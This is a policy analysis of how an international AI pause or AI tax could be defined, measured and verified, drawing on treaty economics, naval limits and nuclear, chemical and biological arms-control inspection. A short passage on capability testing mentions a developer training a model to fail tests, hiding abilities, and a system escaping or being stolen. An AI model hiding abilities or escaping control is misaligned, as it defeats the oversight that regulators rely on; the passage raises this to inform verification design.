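Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this problem in a repeated game that allows only "renegotiation-proof" punishments, which the other countries would not prefer to call off when the time came. He also built a simpler model in which countries choose whether to join a treaty and the members then choose the policy that is best for them as a group. The FAO analysis includes a worked example based on his research.

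Ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Every unit of pollution that any of them avoids is worth 10 to each of the ten, and avoiding q units costs a country q²/8. A country acting alone cuts back until the next unit would cost it 10, which happens at 40 units. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another, so three members each cut back until the next unit would cost 30, at 120 units. The payoffs depend on how many countries join:

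| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

With three members, each outsider gets 6,200. An outsider that joined would get only 5,600, so it stays out. A member that left would get 4,600, the same as it gets by staying, so it has no reason to leave. The treaty therefore settles at three members and achieves about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

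The members' only means of enforcement is to cut back more when a country joins and less when one leaves. Each does this out of self-interest, so the threat is credible. But in a large group, one country's departure makes little difference to the others, so they barely change their policy and the country that left loses little. Other assumptions about costs and benefits can produce treaties with many members, but only if full cooperation would be barely better than no treaty. Barrett's repeated game leads to the same pessimistic conclusion when many countries share the problem.

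In the same model, if there are only two countries, both join. This is encouraging for AI, where the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. But the model leaves out the advantage a rival gains when a country holds back, so it probably makes an AI treaty look easier than it would be.

### Whether governments keep their promises

Barrett's simpler model explains who joins and who stays, but it assumes that members keep their promises. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, thought this assumption was usually fair. They argued that governments seldom set out to break a treaty, and that most apparent breaches happen because the text is unclear, because a government cannot carry out its obligations, or because the changes a treaty requires take time.

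Chayes and Chayes conceded that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, but defended the assumption that states tend to comply as a useful starting point. They argued that officials don't have time to reconsider every commitment, that states rarely sign treaties that don't suit them, and that most people feel some obligation to obey the law. They also mentioned a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who had found only forty interesting cases in two hundred years of American foreign relations in which a commitment became inconvenient and there was a serious question of whether to honor it.

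A government can still use unclear wording to excuse a deliberate evasion. The GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, barred import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, required certain radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometers from the border, and the United States did not react. The Soviets then built another near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometers from the border, and some observers thought the American silence had contributed to this decision. Chayes and Chayes treated the Krasnoyarsk radar as the one clear violation among the many that the United States alleged.

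Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that high compliance proves little, because governments choose which treaties to sign. They gave the analogy of a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. The important measure is a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

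They illustrated this with a repeated game in which two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. As the countries agree to deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each only has to threaten to abandon the deal for two periods. Even if both threaten to abandon it forever, the deepest cut they can sustain is 37.19 percent. The cheater has to lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, but the punishment doesn't have to match the harm the cheater did.

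The historical record fits this fairly well. SALT II, a US–Soviet agreement on nuclear arms, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both sides had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was demanding, and its violations were hard to blame on misunderstanding. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

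Trade agreements became easier to enforce as they became deeper. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and the members authorized retaliation only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, approves retaliation unless all members object.

The strongest counterexamples are treaties from the end of the Cold War that made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, such as the one that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Downs and colleagues suggested that the cuts were shallower than they looked, because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was collapsing. This explanation is plausible, but it is convenient for their theory and hard to test.

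Both schools claim the control of oil pollution from tankers as a success. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged between three and more than thirty times the legal amount. Governments then switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The tanks were easier to check than discharges, which supports Chayes and Chayes's emphasis on openness. But ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. In the simple model, the new rule raised both p and F.

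Governments could write harsher penalties into their treaties. Downs and colleagues think governments choose not to because every leader expects to want an exception someday, for instance to protect an industry in a recession. Leaders therefore prefer penalties that prevent constant cheating but let them cheat when pressure at home is strong enough.

The two schools are partly describing different treaties. Chayes and Chayes may well be right about most breaches of the agreements states have signed. But a pause on frontier AI would be much deeper than nearly all of those agreements, so the warning from Downs and colleagues seems more relevant.

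### What carries over to a tax treaty

Barrett's result applies unchanged to taxes. In the FAO example, the three members could get the same reductions by charging their firms 30 for each unit of pollution. An outsider would still get 6,200 and still lose by joining, because it benefits equally from its neighbors' reductions whether they come from a tax or a limit.

The argument about depth also applies to AI taxes. Tariffs illustrate it well because they are taxes too, although trade treaties set a maximum rate and an AI tax treaty would set a minimum. Governments would probably comply with a treaty for a 2 percent tax on computing, but that would be almost no evidence about whether they would comply with one for a 2,000 percent tax.

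The danger of breakout applies only partly to a tax. A government that undercollects gives its companies an advantage that grows gradually, and other members can respond by cutting their own rates. Their threat to do so is more believable than most because a lower rate helps their own companies.

Incapacity is a bigger problem for taxes than for moratoria. Chayes and Chayes pointed out that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only states conduct such tests. A treaty on private conduct, such as sulfur emissions from power plants and cars, requires a government to pass laws, write regulations and make firms obey them. A pause on private AI training would require this too, but its inspectors might have only a few companies to watch. A tax needs an administration that can measure the tax base and audit returns, so more of the failures to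 comply would be unintentional. More detailed rules would not solve this, because precision creates loopholes, as Chayes and Chayes illustrated with the US tax code.

A government can also obey the terms of a tax treaty and defeat its purpose through fiscal cushioning, by collecting the tax and returning the money as a subsidy. The GATT addressed this kind of maneuver by letting a member complain about any measure that nullified or impaired the benefits it expected from the agreement, even if the measure broke no specific rule. The European Community still subsidized wheat flour and pasta, and according to Downs and colleagues, hardly anyone, including the Europeans, attributed this to confusion about what other countries expected.

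## Deciding what to count

To enforce a technology ban or tax, a government first has to define what it is counting. A ban needs a threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run, and officials only have to know whether a firm has crossed it. A tax requires officials to measure the total amount, because every unit changes the bill. Firms respond to these definitions by staying just under the threshold or by replacing a taxed item with a similar one classified under another name.

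### Why zero is easier to agree on than a number

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) asked how armies come to observe limits that nobody has negotiated. One of his examples is poison gas, which the main armies in Europe did not use against each other in the Second World War. "No gas" was a simpler rule to follow without negotiation than gas only against soldiers, gas only in defense, or no gas without warning. Some of those rules might have made sense, but each side would have had to guess which one the other had in mind, and then how much gas it allowed and where.

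Schelling concluded that a tacit limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. The United States used no atomic weapons in the Korean War. A rule that allowed only small ones would have been much harder to keep, because no size above zero stands out as a natural place to stop. A sharp boundary also makes a breach obvious. An army can creep forward on land, but everyone would recognize an attack across a strait as the end of the agreement. An inspector who finds one gas shell has proved a breach of a total ban without measuring anything.

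The argument is weaker for governments that negotiate openly, because they can write a number into a treaty. Schelling thought simple lines still had some influence in open bargaining. These lines probably matter most later, when one party sees a borderline case and has to decide whether the other has cheated.

AI has few natural zeros, so even a moratorium usually needs a numerical threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds that governments have chosen. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, ten times as much. "No new data centers" is a true zero and easy to check from outside, but it stops a lot of harmless computing. "No new training runs" is just as simple to state, but it would cover students training small models on their laptops.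 "No superintelligence" is less clear, as the two wordings of the Sanders–Casar bill showed that people could disagree about whether it covers a model already on sale.

### What the Washington Naval Treaty left out

The treaty that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington in 1922 tested both kinds of rule. It dealt mainly with capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). Under the simple rule, the five countries agreed not to start building any new ones for ten years, apart from a few listed exceptions. The numerical rule allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

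According to *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994), negotiators measured navies in tons because this was the simplest way. A ship's guns, speed, armor and age usually went together with its tonnage. Negotiators also had to define tonnage. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) counts a ship's weight with its crew, weapons and stores on board but without its fuel, so a navy that had to cross the Pacific did not use up its allowance on oil.

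A capital ship was any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. Navies could build as many ships below that threshold as they liked, because the negotiators could not agree on limits for them. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and the British then refused to limit cruisers and destroyers, which were their main defense against submarines.

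Navies soon built cruisers right up to the limit. Before the First World War, British and American cruisers usually had 6-inch guns and normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons. In 1927 Time magazine counted 25 cruisers of a new type with 8-inch guns, costing about $10 million each: 14 British, four Japanese, three French, two Italian and two American. *Treaty Cruiser*, a military reference page, says the limit had become a lower bound as well as an upper one. Building to the limit also made the ships worse. In 1926 a senior Admiralty official complained that two new British classes carried too many guns and too little armor, especially around the magazines.

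Navies already wanted such ships before the treaty, however. The US Navy had a plan for ten 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920, after its officers had admired Britain's 9,750-ton *Hawkins* class, and Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history website, traces the treaty's limit to the same class. The treaty probably made the largest legal cruiser the standard one, and its ban on new battleships made cruisers more important to every navy. At the next conference, which met in Geneva in 1927 and failed, the Americans also proposed a limit that fitted existing plans. Naval Gazing (2019) notes that their figure, about 250,000 tons of cruisers, matched the number they were planning to buy.

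Aircraft carriers caused more trouble. The treaty capped the number and size of a carrier's guns so that no one could add a flight deck to a battleship and call it a carrier. But it defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count toward a country's total. Japan laid down the *Ryūjō* in 1929, and it displaced about 7,900 tons when complete. By 1936, after alterations, it displaced 10,400 tons. The limit on battleships also encouraged governments to convert unfinished hulls into carriers, as the U.S. Navy notes in its history of the treaty. The limit therefore promoted the type of ship that would replace the battleship in the next war.

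Governments closed part of the gap only in 1930, when the London Naval Treaty divided cruisers into heavy and light ones and limited each. The treaty also limited destroyers to 1,850 tons and 5-inch guns, which, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, kept governments from building bigger ships and labeling them destroyers.

The simple rule worked better than the numerical limits. Fanning credits the treaty with ending the race in capital ships, while some ships built under its numerical limits exceeded them by thousands of tons. Schelling would have expected this, but it is not a clean test, because the three largest navies wanted to save money on battleships anyway.

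### Candidates for AI

Nobody has a natural unit for AI. There are seven main candidates, and somebody already records each of them for another purpose:

| Measure | Who already records it | How well it follows the danger | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Developers and cloud providers | Fairly well, but less each year | Use more computing after training |
| Chips owned | Chipmakers, sellers and data centers | Shows what a company could do | Rent chips |
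| Total research compute | Developers | Well for the speed of progress | Book research as inference |
| Tokens sold | Developers' billing systems | Poorly | Use the model in-house |
| Data-center receipts | Operators and their customers | Poorly | Own the data center |
| Electricity | Utilities | Poorly | Generate power on site |
| Measured capability | Developers and outside testers | Best, if the tests work | Hide abilities or add them later |

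Training FLOP is the usual measure for a ban, including in most of the proposed AI treaties. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, so officials can forbid the run in advance. A very large run is also hard to pass off as something else. But training FLOP is an incomplete measure because training is only one source of capability. A developer can also build on an existing model or let the finished model run longer on each answer. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training needs only 10²⁴ if the model does enough extra work at inference. All the official thresholds he compares ignore inference.

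*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a model with a hundredth of the training compute and a hundred times the inference compute would get the same score. Counting both gives a better estimate of what a model can do, but inference compute, unlike training compute, isn't fixed by the developer and can change with every question. A regulator would have to assume some maximum, and a user with enough chips and a copy of the model could exceed it.

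Chips are easier to count. They are expensive physical objects that only a few companies make, so they are the closest equivalent to the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track by the kilogram. But the same chip can train a dangerous model or run one that answers customers' questions. Counting chips by owner also misses renters, such as the Chinese developers who used restricted chips in overseas data centers. Ansari describes proposals to make cloud providers check who their customers are, as banks do. A chip count would probably need such checks too.

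### Research compute and the inference loophole

Calero estimates that research as a whole takes about ten times as much computing as the final training run. If that is right, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on final runs leaves roughly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of other research uncapped. Most of the improvement in methods comes from that other research. Companies already have to track their computing closely, so the records exist, but they are internal and cover thousands of small jobs.

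Calero would count every operation, including those in failed runs, because he thinks spending and chip-hours are easier to game. He would include any computing that a company controls and whose results benefit its research in some way. The definition needs to be this broad because research and ordinary business can use the same kind of computing. A company's chips do inference both when its current model writes training data or code for the next one and when its finance department uses the model, but only the first use is for research.

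A dishonest company can hide research by recording it as inference. Suppose it uses 20 units of computing for research and 80 for inference, close to the 1-to-4 ratio of training to inference that *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites. If it records 10 of the research units as inference, its research figure falls by half, but its inference figure rises by only 12.5 percent, which growth in customers could easily explain.

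Calero suggests subtracting inference from all the computing a company owns and comparing the result with its research figure. This catches careless mistakes but not lies, because the company supplies the inference figure. Auditors could try to estimate inference independently from customers' bills and the computing each answer takes, but free users would make this harder because they leave no bills. To guard against lies, Calero proposes a second cap, on single training runs, because a company that disguised research as inference would still struggle to hide one enormous job.

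A company can also raise its limit by dividing itself. If each company may use 10²⁷ FLOP a year for research, a parent with ten subsidiaries could claim 10²⁸. Calero proposes adding up the totals of related entities. Ownership records help identify subsidiaries, but not independent companies that agree to divide up experiments and share the results. Published research has a similar effect without any agreement, and Calero concedes that a cap on the whole field might be necessary. Someone would then have to divide the permitted amount among companies.

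### Sales, receipts and electricity

Several of the AI taxes that lawmakers proposed in 2026 use units that companies already bill for. Developers, for example, charge business customers by the token, a small piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, doubts that officials could define such a unit. He told Bloomberg Government (*Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, 2026) that people can divide and rearrange digital things endlessly, and that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble."

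The objection is strong against a fixed charge, such as a thousandth of a cent per token. A developer could redesign its system so that each token carried more text, and owe less for the same work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, avoids much of the problem by proposing a tax set as a percentage of the bill. At a rate of 10 percent, a customer's $1 of tokens produces 10 cents of tax however the developer divides the text. The paper proposes that the compute providers that run the models check the billed tokens and, if that failed, that a rate based on average use apply instead. It accepts that developers may redesign their tokens, since this would save energy. That is reasonable if the tax is meant to raise revenue, but if it is meant to restrain AI, a redesign lets the developer cut its tax without making anything safer.

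With a percentage tax, the dispute is over the price rather than what counts as a token. A company that sells an AI assistant as part of an office software package can claim that nearly all the price is for the software. The bigger gap is in-house use, which may worry people most but involves no sale to tax.

Data-center receipts don't cover computing that a company does in its own data centers, because no one invoices the company for it. Officials would have to estimate what it would have paid to rent that computing. A cap on each company gives firms a reason to split up, and a tax on sales between companies gives them a reason to merge.

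Electricity meters are more reliable, because a utility takes the readings and has its own reasons to get them right. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the difficulty is separating the electricity used for AI from the rest. They ask whether the electricity used by a search engine counts if the searches later become training data. Someone also has to decide whether the developer, the company that offers the model to the public, or the owner of the data center should pay.

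The exact quantity taxed also matters. A tax on the electricity that a data center uses encourages it to use less, while a tax on the capacity that it reserves encourages steadier demand. Ohio already charges for reserved capacity, though through a utility charge rather than a tax. Large data centers there must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity in their contracts for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Either tax might suit a government that worries about the grid, but neither has much to do with whether a model is dangerous, and chips do more computing with each unit of electricity every year.

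### Measuring capability directly

Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to measure the danger. A rule based on such tests would cover a small model with dangerous abilities and exempt a large one that only predicts the weather. But testers need a trained model, so although a ban on capability can stop a company from releasing a system, no one learns that the system violates the ban until it exists. This is a serious defect if the fear is that the system will escape or be stolen.

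A developer could also manipulate test scores by training a model to fail particular tests, and whoever deploys the model can add abilities afterwards. Ansari notes that a modest model can become a powerful agent once someone connects it to tools and a lasting memory. Calero considers the amount of inference per question as a substitute for testing but calls it imperfect.

The sensible compromise is to use FLOP to decide which models to test. Ansari recommends this, describing compute thresholds as a useful first screen that is not enough on its own. The exact threshold then matters less, because a harmless model above it only has to pass some tests. A government that wants to stop training runs before they begin cannot rely on this approach, because the tests come too late.

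### Why a fixed line gets looser

Suppose better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of a every year. After T years, a run of L FLOP produces a model as capable as one that would have taken L × aᵀ at the start. After three years, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore allows a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start if a = 2, or 2.7 × 10²⁷ if a = 3.

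To hold capability steady as methods improve, a government could lower the computing threshold each year. If methods improve threefold a year (a = 3), the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁶ to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years, far below today's European threshold. Even a government that wants to allow slow growth might have to lower it. At the same rate of improvement, the threshold has to fall by a third every year to let capability grow annually by as much as a doubling of computing would bring.

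Better methods and cheaper chips allow more organizations to cross the threshold each year, and Calero adds that the reward for crossing it grows as unused advances build up. Regulators would start by watching a handful of large laboratories and could end up watching thousands of smaller ones.

A fixed dollar tax per FLOP weakens at the same speed, since a developer whose model needs a third of the computing owes a third of the tax. A percentage tax on sales does not weaken in this way. If better methods make AI more useful, customers spend more on it and the tax collects more. However, the rate has no particular connection to the risk.

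### Where bans and taxes suffer most

Small errors near the line matter far more under a ban than under a tax. Suppose a firm's project is worth $100 million and needs a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, when the limit is 10²⁶. By hiding a tenth of the run, the firm appears to comply and keeps the whole $100 million. If it instead owed a $20 million tax proportional to its computing, hiding a tenth would save it $2 million. Disputes over what to count, such as failed runs or synthetic data, are therefore worth fighting to the end under a ban, but often worth settling under a tax. The drift of a fixed line is also worse for a ban, because it can let through a dangerous model that the government meant to forbid, while a tax that has lost a third of its force still has some effect.

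A company can get around a per-company cap by splitting its activity among subsidiaries, but this doesn't lower a flat tax, because ten subsidiaries together owe as much as one parent would. Splitting can lower the tax if small firms are exempt or if the rate rises with size, and Calero's proposed tax on research compute has both features.

Vague categories cause more trouble for taxes than for bans. A ban on giant training runs can ignore almost all the computing in the world, because nobody trains a frontier model unintentionally. A tax on AI electricity or AI services has to separate AI from other activity on every bill, including those of companies that pose no danger. Officials will be tempted to tax whatever is easiest to meter, but the easiest bases to meter are among the least connected to the danger. This hardly matters to a government that mainly wants revenue, but for one that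 wants to restrain the most dangerous work, training FLOP and research compute are better measures. Both depend heavily on records that the developers keep themselves.

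## Inspection under arms control treaties

The earlier examples used an assumed chance of catching a cheater. In practice, that chance depends on what inspectors are looking for and where they may look. Governments have banned or limited nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear tests and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they check compliance in very different ways. Under some of these systems, inspectors can detect a few missing kilograms of plutonium. Under the treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors, the Soviet Union built a secret program with tens of thousands of employees.

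### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes only five countries as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Other members may run reactors and enrich uranium, provided that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check that none of the material goes into bombs. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, so inspectors learn little from looking at the building and instead count the material.

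Each government starts by declaring what it has, and an IAEA guide describes these declarations as the basis of verification. A government must also send preliminary information about a new facility as soon as it decides to build one, which lets the agency plan its measurements. Inspectors then compare the plant's records with the government's reports, check seals and cameras, and weigh or sample the material. For each period they calculate:

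material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Nuclear material accountancy is the closest that arms control comes to a tax audit. If every measurement is perfect and nobody has taken any material, the difference between the recorded and measured stock is zero. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists concealment methods that a tax auditor would recognize. An operator can understate production, overstate waste, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant for an inspection.

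The agency also has to decide how much missing material matters. It uses a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It then estimates how long a government would need to turn each material into bomb parts and sets a goal for detecting a theft:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Traditional detection goal |
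|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that detection should take about as long as making the weapon parts. The IAEA's goal for plutonium metal allows more time than that. A government that took the metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

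The size of the significant quantity matters because inspectors often test only a sample. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, and an inspector tests ten at random. If a thief has replaced eight cans with dummies, the inspector has a 58 percent chance of finding at least one. If the thief needs only four, the chance falls to 35 percent. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. He estimates that the IAEA would need about twice as many inspections to use the lower figure. The agency is chronically short of money, so the choice of figure is partly political.

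Measurement errors are a bigger problem at plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without any theft. Inspectors at such plants also rely on cameras, seals and checks on how the operator runs the process.

The International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't always meet its own inspection goals. In 2000 it fully met the quantity goal at 88 percent of the 276 facilities with material that a state could use in a bomb without further enrichment, and the timeliness goals at 85 percent, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017). These figures are old, and a missed goal means inspectors checked too little, not that they found a theft.

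### The sites Iraq did not declare

Accounting can only detect the removal of material from a government's declared stock. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at a site they had been visiting.

In response, the IAEA began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Governments that accept it must describe their whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces to test for traces of uranium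 or plutonium. The agency also works out every plausible way a particular country could get a significant quantity of nuclear material and plans its checks to cover them.

Tiny traces of material can expose a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea told inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Some plutonium turns into the element americium as it ages, so chemists can estimate when someone last purified it. The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. This proved that the declaration was false but did not establish how much plutonium was missing. North Korea later left the treaty.

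The system still has gaps. For instance, the NPT bans nuclear explosives but not all military uses of nuclear material, so a government may withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel naval reactors. Inspectors also see only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states and particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

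### Detecting nuclear tests from abroad

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions and provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world, most of which now operate. The plan calls for 170 seismic stations to record ground vibrations, 11 stations to detect sound in the oceans, 60 to detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 to collect radioactive particles. Half of those 80 are also meant to detect radioactive gases.

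North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, when the network was only partly complete. The explosion was smaller than one kiloton, less than a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb, but more than 20 of the seismic stations recorded it. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while an earthquake slides one block past another, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, because a large pile of ordinary explosives could produce similar ones. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, about 7,000 km away, found traces of radioactive xenon. Analysts calculated how the wind would have carried the gas and concluded that the traces fitted a release from North Korea.

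North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, was an easier case for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network than a secret test would be, because North Korea announced its plans and confirmed the explosion afterwards. Its second test, in 2009, was more powerful, but the network found no radioactive gas from it. A government could also muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The treaty allows inspections on the ground to settle such doubts, but it isn't in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't.

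### How air measurements exposed illegal CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, relies on governments to report how much of each banned chemical they produce. One of these chemicals, CFC-11, was widely used to make insulating foam. The treaty required even developing countries to stop producing it by 2010, and reported production had fallen to almost nothing.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling much more slowly than expected. They estimated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons, or 25 percent, since 2012. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, but these leaks could not plausibly explain the increase, so someone was probably making the chemical again.

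Stations in South Korea and Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind came from eastern China. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and his colleagues used these measurements to estimate that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tons a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and studies published in 2021 showed that emissions had fallen back sharply by 2019.

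The measurements worked because CFC-11 has no known natural source and stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years. Legal production was also zero, so new emissions on this scale pointed to a breach. If governments had taxed CFC-11 instead of banning it, its use would have been legal, and investigators would have had to compare the measured total with everyone's tax returns to find evasion.

Detection was slow, though. About five years passed before anyone published the evidence. Detection also depended on geography. Many regions have no monitoring stations downwind, which is partly why the source of the rest of the increase is uncertain.

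### Chemical weapons and the inspections nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its members had to declare their stocks, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched them destroy about 72,000 tons of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023.

Inspectors also routinely visit chemical plants. The treaty groups chemicals by how dangerous they are and how useful they are to industry, with stricter rules for the more dangerous ones. Phosgene, for example, was used as a poison gas in the First World War, but factories now use it to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tons of it a year has to declare its production, and inspectors can visit if it makes more than 200 tons. They usually have to give five days' notice. According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and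 Volpe, 2023), chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets.

Routine visits under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only sites that a government has declared. To cover undeclared sites, the treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused government has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused government can cover sensitive equipment and take up to 108 hours to let inspectors inside the perimeter, which may be long enough to remove some evidence.

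No government has requested a challenge inspection in the nearly three decades since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. An accuser might have to reveal how it got its information, and if inspectors found nothing, the accused would look innocent. Britain did not request one in 2018, when it blamed Russia for using Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Six months earlier, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. They relied on samples and witnesses from the attacks, so they established the breach only after it had killed people.

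### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. A nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat hid much of the work behind vaccine and pharmaceutical research. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued about the cause for years. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted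 in 1992 that the program had existed.

The treaty's members spent several years drafting inspection rules, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put commercial and defense secrets at risk. Inspections would have been difficult anyway. A few vials of bacteria can be enough to grow a large supply, so inspectors would have no threshold amount to check for, like the 8 kg used for plutonium, and a laboratory can quickly destroy its stock before a visit.

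### Why governments refuse inspections

The American objection in 2001 is an example of a general problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also help an enemy attack. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns its layout and what else is there.

They built a model in which one government might arm in secret and another might inspect it. In each period, secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G, but the other government then finds out and withdraws the benefits of the agreement, worth S. Inspectors have a probability τ of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded, which also ends the agreement. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, the government complies as long as:

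λG − k ≤ [λ + (1 − λ)τ]S

Suppose a government values successful arming at 60 and the agreement at 20, and loses 1 with each attempt to arm. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, inspectors have to catch at least 17 percent of failed attempts to deter it. If the chance is 30 percent, they have to catch at least 79 percent. Inspectors therefore have to catch a larger share of failed attempts when a government can arm faster.

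The need for secrecy limits how much inspection a government can allow. If inspectors learn too much, the other government would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If the government in the example can safely admit only enough inspectors to catch 50 percent of the failed attempts, an agreement is possible for the slower technology but not for the faster one.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspections, the other government would know about a breach immediately and could respond as well as it could have without an agreement. That seems too optimistic for a moratorium that both sides observe, because a government that has closed its own laboratories may respond more slowly.

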